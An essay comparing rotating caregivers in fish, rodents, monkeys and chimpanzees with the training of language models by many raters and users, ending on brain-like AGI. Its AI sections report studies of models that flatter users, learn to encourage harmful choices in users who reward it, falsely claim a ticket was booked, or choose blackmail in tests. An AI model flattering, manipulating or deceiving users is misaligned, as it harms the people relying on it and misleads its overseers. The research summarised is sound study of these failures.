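Researchers can often decide who looks after a young animal, which they can rarely do with a human infant. They can split a brood of fish in two, put several mouse mothers in one nest or change the routine of a chimpanzee nursery, and then observe how the young behave months or years later. Some species have shared the care of their young for so long that their infants may have evolved to be raised that way.

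Shared care may affect social behavior through an individual's upbringing or through traits its species has evolved. A mouse from a shared nest may learn to get on with other mice, even though it was born no different from a mouse raised by its mother alone. A marmoset, a small South American monkey whose whole group helps with the young, may be born inclined to call out to its helpers, and might do so even if a single adult raised it. Rearing experiments test for the first effect. Comparisons between species can detect the second, but usually can't separate it from the first, because the young of different species differ in both genes and upbringing.

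### Fish raised with and without adults

The cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher* lives in Lake Tanganyika in groups made up of a breeding pair, their offspring and usually several helpers, which guard the young against predators. Bigger fish outrank smaller ones, and a small fish that provokes its superiors may lose its place in the territory and the protection that comes with it. It therefore has to judge when to threaten, attack or give in.

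Arnold and Taborsky (2009), in *Social experience in early ontogeny has lasting effects on social skills*, tested whether growing up among adults improves this judgement. They divided each of 12 broods in half ten days after hatching. For two months, one half lived with the breeding pair, plus two helpers in six of the broods. The other half lived behind an opaque partition with only their siblings. All the young then spent about a month without adults. The researchers then staged 64 contests between young fish of the same length, one of which already occupied the only shelter in the tank.

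Compared with those that had grown up with only siblings, shelter owners that had grown up with adults made more threat displays, which use less energy than attacks, and intruders that had grown up with adults submitted more often. These differences appeared mainly when the opponent had also grown up with adults, and those contests ended sooner. Five of the 32 owners that had grown up with only siblings lost their shelters, compared with none of the 32 that had grown up with adults. This difference is of borderline statistical significance.

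The adults never interacted with the young during the two months, so they did not train them directly. But they did guard them, which may have given the young more time to interact with one another. Towards the end of that period, the young in the halves with adults attacked and submitted to their siblings more often than those in the halves without. Hormones that the adults released into the water could also have affected the young. Adding helpers to the breeding pair made no detectable difference, so the effect depended on having adults present, whatever their number.

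La Loggia, Wilson and Taborsky (2024), in *Early social complexity influences social behaviour but not social trajectories*, came closer to varying the number of caregivers. They raised young cichlids for 60 days in groups with either three or ten older fish, then kept them with only their siblings for another 60 days. After that, they put 40 of the young fish, one at a time, in a tank with a fish about a quarter longer. Those from the larger groups submitted sooner, and their submission rose more steeply as the bigger fish's aggression became more serious.

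This looks like better judgement rather than timidity, because the fish adjusted their response to the threat. But the bigger fish were no more likely to tolerate them in the territory, so the benefit is uncertain. The large groups also contained fish of more sizes and ranks, and this variety may have mattered more than the number of fish.

Early group size had no detectable effect on aggression towards smaller fish. It also had no detectable effect at a year old on exploring, helping a breeding pair or leaving to breed elsewhere, although only 27 fish were left to test. In an earlier study, *Divergence of developmental trajectories is triggered interactively* (Fischer, Bohn and colleagues, 2017), fish raised with adults later helped less and were less likely to leave than fish raised without any, according to La Loggia and colleagues. Being raised without adults therefore seems to change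 more of a cichlid's later behaviour than being raised with three instead of ten.

### Mice and rats in shared nests

House mice sometimes pool their litters, and the mothers then nurse one another's pups. The neuroscientist Igor Branchi and his colleagues reproduced this in the laboratory by letting three mothers share a nest until weaning. According to La Loggia and colleagues, mice from communal nests later groomed and sniffed their cage mates more than mice from single-mother nests did. They also settled more quickly into dominant and subordinate roles, so they fought somewhat less.

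Communal nests have mixed effects on the behaviour of mice, although researchers often call them "social enrichment" and *The relevance of a rodent cohort in the Consortium on Individual Development* treats them as the opposite of a harsh start in life. In *Communal breeding affects offspring behaviours associated with a competitive social environment*, a study of 41 male house mice of recent wild ancestry, those from communal nests explored more but were also more competitive towards unrelated males.

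The effect of communal rearing on anxiety depends on the species. Researchers usually measure anxiety by how much time an animal spends in the exposed middle of a box or on the unwalled arms of a raised maze. *Rodent models in neuroscience research* compares experiments in which a mother raised her pups either alone or in a group of four females. Communal rearing made mice more anxious as adults, but it made rats markedly less anxious.

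The two species may be born with different responses to a crowded nest, or their mothers may have treated them differently. In *Outcomes of early social experiences on glucocorticoid and endocannabinoid systems*, rat mothers who shared a nest in threes each cared for pups less often than mothers on their own. With three mothers present, each pup could still have received as much care as usual or more.

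A communal nest changes the number of caregivers and probably their responsiveness, but continuity stays high because the same mothers remain until weaning. The nest also holds more pups, so a mouse that is good at handling rivals may have learned this from its many nestmates, regardless of how many mothers cared for it. *Subtle differences in family size mediate object play in young ravens* notes the same ambiguity in other species, where a larger rearing group gives the young more chances to learn about others but also more competition and stress.

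### Rhesus monkeys raised by their peers

Companions of the same age can replace some of what a mother provides. The American psychologist Harry Harlow and later researchers separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and raised some of them in groups with no adult. These infants were always with the same companions, but none of the companions was calmer or more competent than they were.

In a 2003 study by Bastian and colleagues, which Arnold and Taborsky cite, monkeys raised by peers or by their mothers reached a higher social rank than monkeys that had had little contact with others of their kind. But Fahlke and colleagues found in 2000 that peer-raised monkeys had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood and drank more alcohol than mother-raised monkeys when separated from their companions. Growing up with peers seems to have been enough for monkeys to learn their place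 in a group, but not to make them resilient to separation.

In 1971 Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that six-month-old monkeys raised in complete isolation recovered nearly all their social abilities after living with normal monkeys three months younger. In earlier attempts, companions of the same age had helped less. Young monkeys also learn social behavior from those they live with. Frans de Waal and Denise Johanowicz found that young rhesus monkeys made up after fights more often if they had lived with a more tolerant species of macaque.

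Peer-rearing removes an infant monkey's one adult caregiver but leaves its companions in place, so these experiments do not reproduce a nursery with rotating staff. The monkeys' stress supports the view that stable companions cannot fully replace a responsive adult, but it is not evidence that a change of adults does harm. Kibbutz children had their parents as well as their age group, so they were much better off than these monkeys in adult care, which seems to have been what mattered.

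### Two kinds of care in a chimpanzee nursery

The Yerkes primate centre in Georgia raised infant chimpanzees in a nursery when their mothers could not care for them well enough to keep them alive. From 1990, some received "responsive care" in addition to standard care. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees*, by Bard, Bakeman and colleagues (2014), describes both regimes. The attachment figures in the last row come from *Long-term Effects of Infant Attachment Organization on Adult Behavior and Health*, by Clay, Bloomsmith and colleagues.

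| | Standard care | Responsive care |
|---|---|---|
| Infants per caregiver | About 13 | 1 or 2 |
| Contact with caregivers | 60 minutes a day | 300 minutes each weekday |
| Time spent encouraging normal chimpanzee behaviour | None | 7–15 minutes an hour |
| Disorganized attachment at 12 months | 72% of 29 | 41% of 17 |

Both groups lived with other infants their own age. Under standard care, people fed the chimpanzees and kept them healthy but left them to learn from one another. The responsive caregivers had learned to act somewhat like chimpanzee mothers and spent about as much time encouraging the infants' skills as mothers at the centre did.

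*Enhancement of attachment and cognitive development of young nursery-reared chimpanzees* (van IJzendoorn, Bard and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) reports the first use of the Strange Situation with chimpanzees, on 46 nursery-reared infants and their human caregivers. The infants reacted to separations and reunions in recognisable ways. When the caregiver returned, disorganized infants tended to rock, freeze or clutch a towel instead of going to her for comfort. Under standard care, the distribution of attachment classifications resembled that of children in Greek and Romanian orphanages. Infants given responsive care also scored better on a test of mental development at nine months.

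The gap in disorganized attachment is 31 percentage points, but with so few animals the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 60. The groups also come partly from different years, because the first infants studied at the nursery were born in 1987, before responsive care began. Still, both groups had lost their mothers, lived in the same nursery and had other infants for company, so hunger or the loss of the mother is unlikely to explain the difference.

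The experiment mainly compares more and less responsive care. Each responsive caregiver had one or two infants instead of 13, so she could also give them far more time, and the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from her training. It does not test the effect of turnover, because it was not designed to keep caregivers longer in one group than in the other.

Responsive care improved social behaviour as well as attachment. Bard and colleagues measured cooperativeness (how readily an infant joined in simple give-and-take with an adult) and joint attention (the ability to attend to a person and an object together). At 12 months, the responsive-care chimpanzees were more cooperative than a standard sample of American babies, but the babies were better at joint attention. This comparison is loose because other examiners had tested the babies about 30 years earlier. The difference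 between the two groups of chimpanzees is more informative because it shows that an ape's willingness to cooperate with people depends partly on how people have treated it.

Clay and colleagues traced some of the chimpanzees as adults. Among the 20 whose behaviour they could observe, disorganized attachment in infancy accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in stereotyped rocking. Those with organized attachments had above-average wellbeing, while the others were about average. These results could be misleading, because the centre had moved more than half of the original animals elsewhere, and not at random. Evidence of lasting damage to chimpanzees' relationships with each other is weaker. According to *Effects of Hand-Rearing and Group Size on Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Social Competence*, Clay's group did not find that greater exposure to humans during hand-rearing changed how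 chimpanzees behaved socially with each other. Chimpanzees raised in severe isolation fared much worse, and *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* recounts that many could not mate, raise infants or live normally in a group.

Disorganized attachment does not seem to be normal for chimpanzees. Rolland, Nodé-Langlois and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of organized but not disorganized attachment in wild Western chimpanzee offspring*, watched wild mothers and their young in Côte d'Ivoire for 3,795 hours. None of the 50 young chimpanzees attacked its mother or rocked back and forth. When frightened, some sought out their mothers more than others their age did and some relied on them less, much like secure and avoidant children. However, a wild infant whose mother badly neglects it will probably die, so the researchers may have seen only infants whose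 care was good enough to keep them alive.

### How shared care might have made infants sociable

In chimpanzees the mother does nearly all the work of raising an infant, while human mothers have help. The American anthropologist Sarah Hrdy believes that this difference explains much of why people care what others think. Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, set out the argument in detail. It runs as follows:

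1. By about two million years ago, our ancestors were having children who grew slowly and needed a great deal of food, and were having them closer together than other apes. No mother could feed several such children alone, so she relied on fathers, grandmothers and others.
2. A mother who depends on help does better if she adjusts her commitment to the help available. With little support and a weak newborn, she might save her strength for a later child. An ape mother, by contrast, may go on carrying a dead infant for days.
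3. An infant could therefore no longer take even its mother's care for granted. It had to keep her interested and also attract other people, who had less reason to look after it.
4. Infants learned from the results. A smile or sound that brought food or a cuddle was worth repeating, and infants who noticed what different people liked could adapt to each of them.
5. Those who were best at this were most likely to survive. Over many generations, selection favoured infants who took an interest in other people's intentions and feelings, and who found approval rewarding in itself.

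Hrdy and Burkart call anything an infant does to be chosen for care "ingratiating behaviour". The behaviour need not be deliberate. A baby laughs when her aunt picks her up because she is enjoying herself, but if her laughter makes the aunt pick her up more often, it can also help her survive.

The fourth step is about development and the fifth about evolution. Because development comes first, the argument does not require a new gene for understanding other minds at the start. Apes already have some understanding of what others want. Shared care would lead infants in each generation to develop this ability further, and selection could then act on differences in how well they used it.

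Some features of human babies fit the hypothesis that humans evolved with shared care. Newborns are 10 to 14 percent fat, compared with 3 to 4 percent in chimpanzees, and Hrdy and Burkart suggest that the fat partly serves to signal a baby's health to potential caregivers. Babies start to babble at about five to seven months, around the age when helpers in forager societies begin to offer them solid food. But fat also keeps a newborn warm and supplies energy to the growing brain, and babbling could simply be practice for speech. Hrdy and Burkart acknowledge that their reconstruction is speculative.

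People can also be good at pleasing others without being kind. By three or four, children use flattery to win goodwill. Hrdy and Burkart think that people's circumstances and aims largely determine whether the wish to impress makes them generous or self-serving. Someone who has learned to conform may become fair or cruel, depending on how their group behaves.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that shared care may weaken natural selection against poor mothering, because other people can keep a child alive when its mother is frightening or neglectful. This could help explain why disorganized attachment occurs in humans at all, although the idea is as speculative as Hrdy's account.

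### What marmosets can do

Marmosets and tamarins are the best living comparison with humans. They are the only other primates in which helpers, as well as parents, provide much of the young's food. A mother usually has twins and becomes pregnant again almost immediately, so other group members must carry and feed the infants. Among wild golden lion tamarins, helpers, mostly males, supply up to 90 percent of the young's diet near the end of weaning.

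Infant marmosets beg noisily for food and also produce long streams of mixed-up bits of adult calls, like a baby's babbling. The babbling peaks around weaning, when infants need helpers most, and adults are more likely to approach an infant that is babbling. Older juveniles sometimes start babbling again when new infants arrive. This fits Hrdy's account of how an infant attracts help, and it happens in an animal whose brain is a tiny fraction of the size of ours.

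An experiment by Asif Ghazanfar's group found that infant marmosets progressed faster to clear, adult-sounding calls when their own calls were answered more reliably. For 40 minutes a day during their first two months, the researchers separated twins from their parents and answered their calls with recordings of the parents. One twin got consistent replies, and the other got less reliable ones. Because both twins heard the same parents, the experiment varied responsiveness while holding the number and identity of the caregivers constant, which none of the studies of human institutions did. It did not measure how secure the twins felt.

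Marmoset infants distinguish between their many caregivers by how each one treats them, even though the species has shared infant care for a very long time. Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues found that captive infants avoided caregivers who tended to reject them, and made unhappy calls when those caregivers handled them.

### Comparing species on spontaneous helping

If shared care selects for kindness towards others, species with more shared care should be more helpful. Burkart and colleagues tested this in a 2014 paper, using 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. An animal could pull a board to bring food within reach of the rest of its group, but could not get the food itself. The researchers counted how often animals pulled the board for others without prompting. The amount of care a species' infants receive from individuals other than the mother predicted this better than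 any other factor they examined, including brain size. Marmosets and tamarins were generally generous, as were humans.

Several species of marmoset and tamarin may all help with the young because they inherited the habit from one ancestor, so they do not count as independent evidence. Statistical methods can allow for shared ancestry, but they cannot supply more examples. Hrdy and Burkart themselves say that extensive feeding by helpers arose only twice among primates, in humans and in the marmoset family. Anything else the two share could therefore be the real explanation of their generosity.

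The comparison also cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing. The marmosets tested have usually grown up among helpers who offered them food, so they could have learned to be generous. The responsive-care chimpanzees show that rearing can change how cooperative an ape is within its lifetime. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to raise some marmosets without helpers and see whether they still fed others.

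A more serious objection is that most animals with helpers, including many birds and social insects, show no sign of the social understanding that Hrdy wants to explain. Marmosets follow another animal's gaze but do not seem to register what it sees. They also show no concern for their reputation, since they help no more when others are watching. Adult tamarins call their young to hidden prey and stop once the young have become skilled, apparently without any idea of what the young know.

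Hrdy and Burkart accept these findings and reply that shared care had a different effect on humans because our ancestors already had the brains of apes. A marmoset that needs help can only call and beg, but an ape in the same position can start to work out what its helpers want. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Only our own lineage has had both shared care and an ape's brain, so comparing other species cannot confirm that the combination mattered.

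Hrdy and Burkart note that chimpanzees raised by attentive human caregivers as well as their mothers are keener to help than wild ones, and that human-raised chimpanzees point at things they want, which wild apes almost never do. In an experiment they describe, five-year-olds explained a computer game to an unseen partner, and spent longer explaining it if they thought the partner was a toddler. The more days the children had spent in day care before the age of four, the more they adapted to what the partner was likely to know. Both results suggest that contact with more people brings out an interest in other minds. But human-raised apes also get unusual amounts of teaching, and the families of children in day care may differ from other families.

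### Why a result may not carry over

In a species whose infants have long had many caregivers, both the infants and the caregivers will have adapted to shared care. Marmoset adults check on infants riding on another animal's back and are eager to take over, and the infants call when they need something. Newborn chimpanzees cling to their mothers nearly all the time and seldom need to call. If a researcher passed a newborn chimpanzee between caregivers who waited for it to cry, they might not notice when it was hungry, even if they would have fed a marmoset promptly. The chimpanzee would then be neglected despite having as many caregivers as a well-tended marmoset.

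We cannot infer that shared care would suit an ape because it succeeds in marmosets, or that it harms children if it failed in an ape. Even mice and rats, which are much more alike than marmosets and chimpanzees, differed in whether a communal nest made them anxious.

If Hrdy is right, human infants, unlike infant chimpanzees, are adapted to having several caregivers. But they would be adapted to the kind of shared care found in forager camps, where the mother and a few familiar people stay involved. A nursery where strangers replace one another every few months departs from that pattern at least as much as a mother raising a child alone in a flat. Researchers do not know whether human infants form several attachments more readily than other infant apes would, because other apes almost never have the chance.

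## Language models shaped by many raters and users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the nearest existing case of an artificial learner whose teachers keep changing, though they differ from children far more than chimpanzees do. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Paid raters judge samples of the model's answers during training, and millions of users may add their reactions after its release, without any of these people needing to stay.

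A language model rated by many people is only partly like a child raised by many caregivers. It has no attachment drive, so its training doesn't make it seek out one particular person or protest when she leaves. It has little or no memory of the individuals who rated it. It has also learned most of what it knows from text, including how kind and cruel people talk, before any rater sees its answers. We can learn from such a model what happens to a learner's habits when the people who reward it disagree or reward the wrong thing, but not what losing a caregiver does to a learner that cares about people. This limits what we can infer about an AGI with human-like social drives.

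### How preference training works

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through preference training, which adjusts it toward answers that raters prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text. It can continue almost any passage but does not reliably act as an assistant.
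2. They train it further on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models.
3. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
4. From many such choices, developers train a second program, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.

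The fourth step usually relies on a formula that links scores to choices. If u(a) is the score of answer a, then:

chance that a rater prefers a to b = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

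The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity. Ten thousand raters who judged exactly alike would therefore produce the same reward model as one rater who made all the comparisons. Replacing raters partway through matters only if the new ones judge differently from those they replace. None of the studies of children could so cleanly separate the effect of keeping the same caregivers from the effect of caregivers agreeing with one another.

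### When raters disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

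Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem. Answer A frankly lists its faults, answer B mixes criticism with praise, and answer C only praises. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (frank)** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B (mixed)** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
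| **C (praise only)** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Answer B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. B ranks first because it beats C every time, whereas A beats C only 60 percent of the time. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three win rates exactly. Fitting the formula to these win rates gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Those scores imply that raters would choose B over A 58 percent of the time, but they actually do so 40 percent of the time.

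B is a decent answer, since every rater puts it first or second, but it wins only because C is among the options. If raters compared only A and B, A would win by 60 to 40, so developers can change what a model learns by changing which answers they show people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. In this example, if more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's sum would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

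A child whose mother forbids sweets before dinner and whose grandmother hands them out can learn whom to ask. By contrast, the reward model cannot distinguish between raters, so it pushes the language model toward giving everyone the same answer.

Training a model on many people's choices can hurt a minority with strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most students a little time but may keep a poor student from going to college. Comparisons record which answer a rater preferred but not by how much, and the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

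Their partial remedy was a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, with a wider range where raters seem to disagree. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots. A version that used the low end of each range did so for 13 percent, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. Those were 2023 models, but the result shows that developers can detect some disagreement without knowing who the raters were.

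Some disagreement comes only from carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentively each user compares answers and leaving out casual feedback. This would help as long as the method can distinguish a careless user from an attentive one with unusual tastes.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Raters can also teach a model bad behaviour when they agree with one another. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began restoring the previous version because the update was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

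OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the button ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

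The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Continuity might therefore matter even to a learner without attachments. A parent who praises everything a child does has to live with the result, but a thumbs-up records only how a user felt about one answer at the time, not what she thinks of the model after a year of daily use.

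*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live experiment at Meta that better isolates the effect of users' reactions. People can attach a heart to a message from the Meta AI chatbot, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight the hearts had alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the versions. A small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28 percent.

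The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model also began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

People do not necessarily reward flattery in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of human choices, using an automated grader that had matched human judgements about 92 percent of the time. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable, and the preference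 for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

The preference for agreeable answers differed widely between two groups of raters. When users made false claims about morals or other people, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values from raters in five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The datasets also contain different conversations, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, but even a slight preference for agreement could matter if training reinforced it thousands of times.

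### Learning to treat users differently

A model trained on pooled ratings learns one way of behaving because the ratings don't identify who is judging. But a user often reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she then rates. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might do with this information. They had other language models play the users, so no real person was at risk.

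In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Some gave the chatbot a good rating if it encouraged them, and others did not. Short descriptions of the users contained clues about which kind they were. After repeated rounds of training on the ratings, the chatbot encouraged the users who would rate it well for doing so and gave the others proper advice. This happened even when only 2 percent of users rewarded bad advice. It also happened when the descriptions did not call those users gullible, which means the chatbot could learn from other clues.

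This resembles how infants may learn which smile wins over which helper, though the model had no desire for company. Standard sycophancy tests detected no problem in the model trained on the 2 percent, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behavior.

Attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip.

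The experiments show that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not that it commonly does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the trained models were small and are now old. But the design matters less given the 2 percent finding, since only a few real users would have to react like the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can use only weaknesses that raters share. The anonymity that leads to Borda counting therefore also gives raters some protection.

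More recent experiments have tested whether finished models treat users differently. Many chatbots now store a profile of each user and add it to the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. The profile raised the rate of wrongful agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus, so a profile doesn't necessarily make a model much more sycophantic.

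The models also responded to the tone of a single message. When given no profile, they wrongly agreed 34 percent of the time with people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent for people who seemed open to it.

It is less clear whether profiles make models adapt to the individual or agree more with everyone. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions on which profiles had led to sycophantic answers. At least three quarters of the profiles had this effect on 58 percent of these questions, while a quarter or fewer had it on only 5.5 percent. That suggests a general shift toward agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the wrong person hardly changed the answers, which suggests that the match between profile and message matters. The two tests used different questions and profiles, and neither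 is conclusive.

In politics, at least, some of the adaptation depends on guesses about the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models changed their stance when given only a label for the user's identity, which requires inferring what such a person probably believes. Giving a model both the label and the user's opinion shifted its stance by less than the sum of their separate effects.

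The models were not learning during these tests. The results show that a model's answers depend on the user, but not that users' feedback taught it to adjust them. It could have learned this from text, because people also adjust what they say to their listeners. This habit is also not inevitable, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles were associated with more agreement in several models but not in GPT 5.1.

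Adapting to a user can also be harmless. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training with simulated users who each had a fixed preference, such as for detailed, professional answers. An automated judge then compared answers only on style, not correctness, so the test can show whether a model has picked up a user's preference but not whether it has also picked up the user's mistakes.

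### Written standards and automated graders

A company can also make its training consistent by writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document relies more on principles and less on rigid rules than before, but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training texts and to rank answers.

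Another language model can rank the answers by scoring how well each one fits the standard. This automated grader can apply the same text to millions of answers, and it will still be available after everyone who wrote the text has left. Group homes with changing staff rely on their rulebooks for similar continuity.

Teaching a model the reasons behind a standard seems to work better than training it on particular cases. *Teaching Claude why* reports Anthropic's tests of its own models, including one in which a model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Training on very similar situations made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved behaviour even in situations unlike those in the texts. In related experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet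 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic found that example answers and a variety of training tasks also helped.

An automated grader applies the same standard to every answer it scores, so any flaw in that standard affects them all, while a human rater's odd taste affects only the answers she judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether reward models, a type of automated grader, overvalue features such as flattery, length and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +.36 with the reward models' preferences and −.12 with people's.

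The instructions given to a grader can accidentally encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for 20 admirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model on each set of criteria, and on a reversed set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, wrongful agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the original criteria and 36.9 percent with the reversed ones. This gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the original criteria sometimes increased wrongful agreement and sometimes reduced it.

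### How closely models follow the standards

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test used 596 prompts that covered every part of the Spec dealing with text conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that passed |
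|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, although some of it reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be noise. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, because the prompts describe simple everyday situations and a trivial lapse counts as much as a serious one. The top-scoring model also graded the answers and may have favoured those like its own, but people checked the grading criteria against human verdicts on sample answers.

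*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier outside audit, tested models against their own makers' published rules, using a model from the same company as judge. Anthropic's model complied in 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which gives some reassurance about self-grading. Those models are now old, and Google's rules came from a 2022 research project.

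The audit also shows how a grader can follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. One of OpenAI's rules was that models should try to prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and a disclaimer that they lack expertise. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions could have saved a life. If developers had used those judges in training, the models would have learned to withhold the instructions.

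Anthropic concedes that Claude's answers "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and outsiders have trouble finding out how often they fall short. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that companies do not always make clear which parts of a standard they have tested. It adds that testing may get harder as models become better at recognising their situation.

A written standard also needs people who understand it and have the authority to enforce it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, but experienced staff who knew the Spec well tried out each new model by hand, and some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later said it would let such judgements block a release even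 when the metrics were good.

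## What rotating caregivers would mean for a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI is a system whose learning and motivation would work much as they do in the human brain. Unlike a chatbot, it might show what losing a caregiver would do to an artificial learner. Nobody has built one, so any claim about how it would respond to its caregivers is an inference. Its response would also depend on which drives its programmers give it, a question that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked on for years.

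### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting parts, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, starts out almost blank and builds knowledge and plans from experience. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It supplies the rewards that shape learning, so pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good.

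Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces even compassion and the desire for justice to these inborn rewards. He cites research that found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. He also notes that if the reward for MuZero, a game-playing program, were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Many evolutionary psychologists would dispute his claim that the cortex starts out blank, but the argument about upbringing requires only that a learner have some inborn reward.

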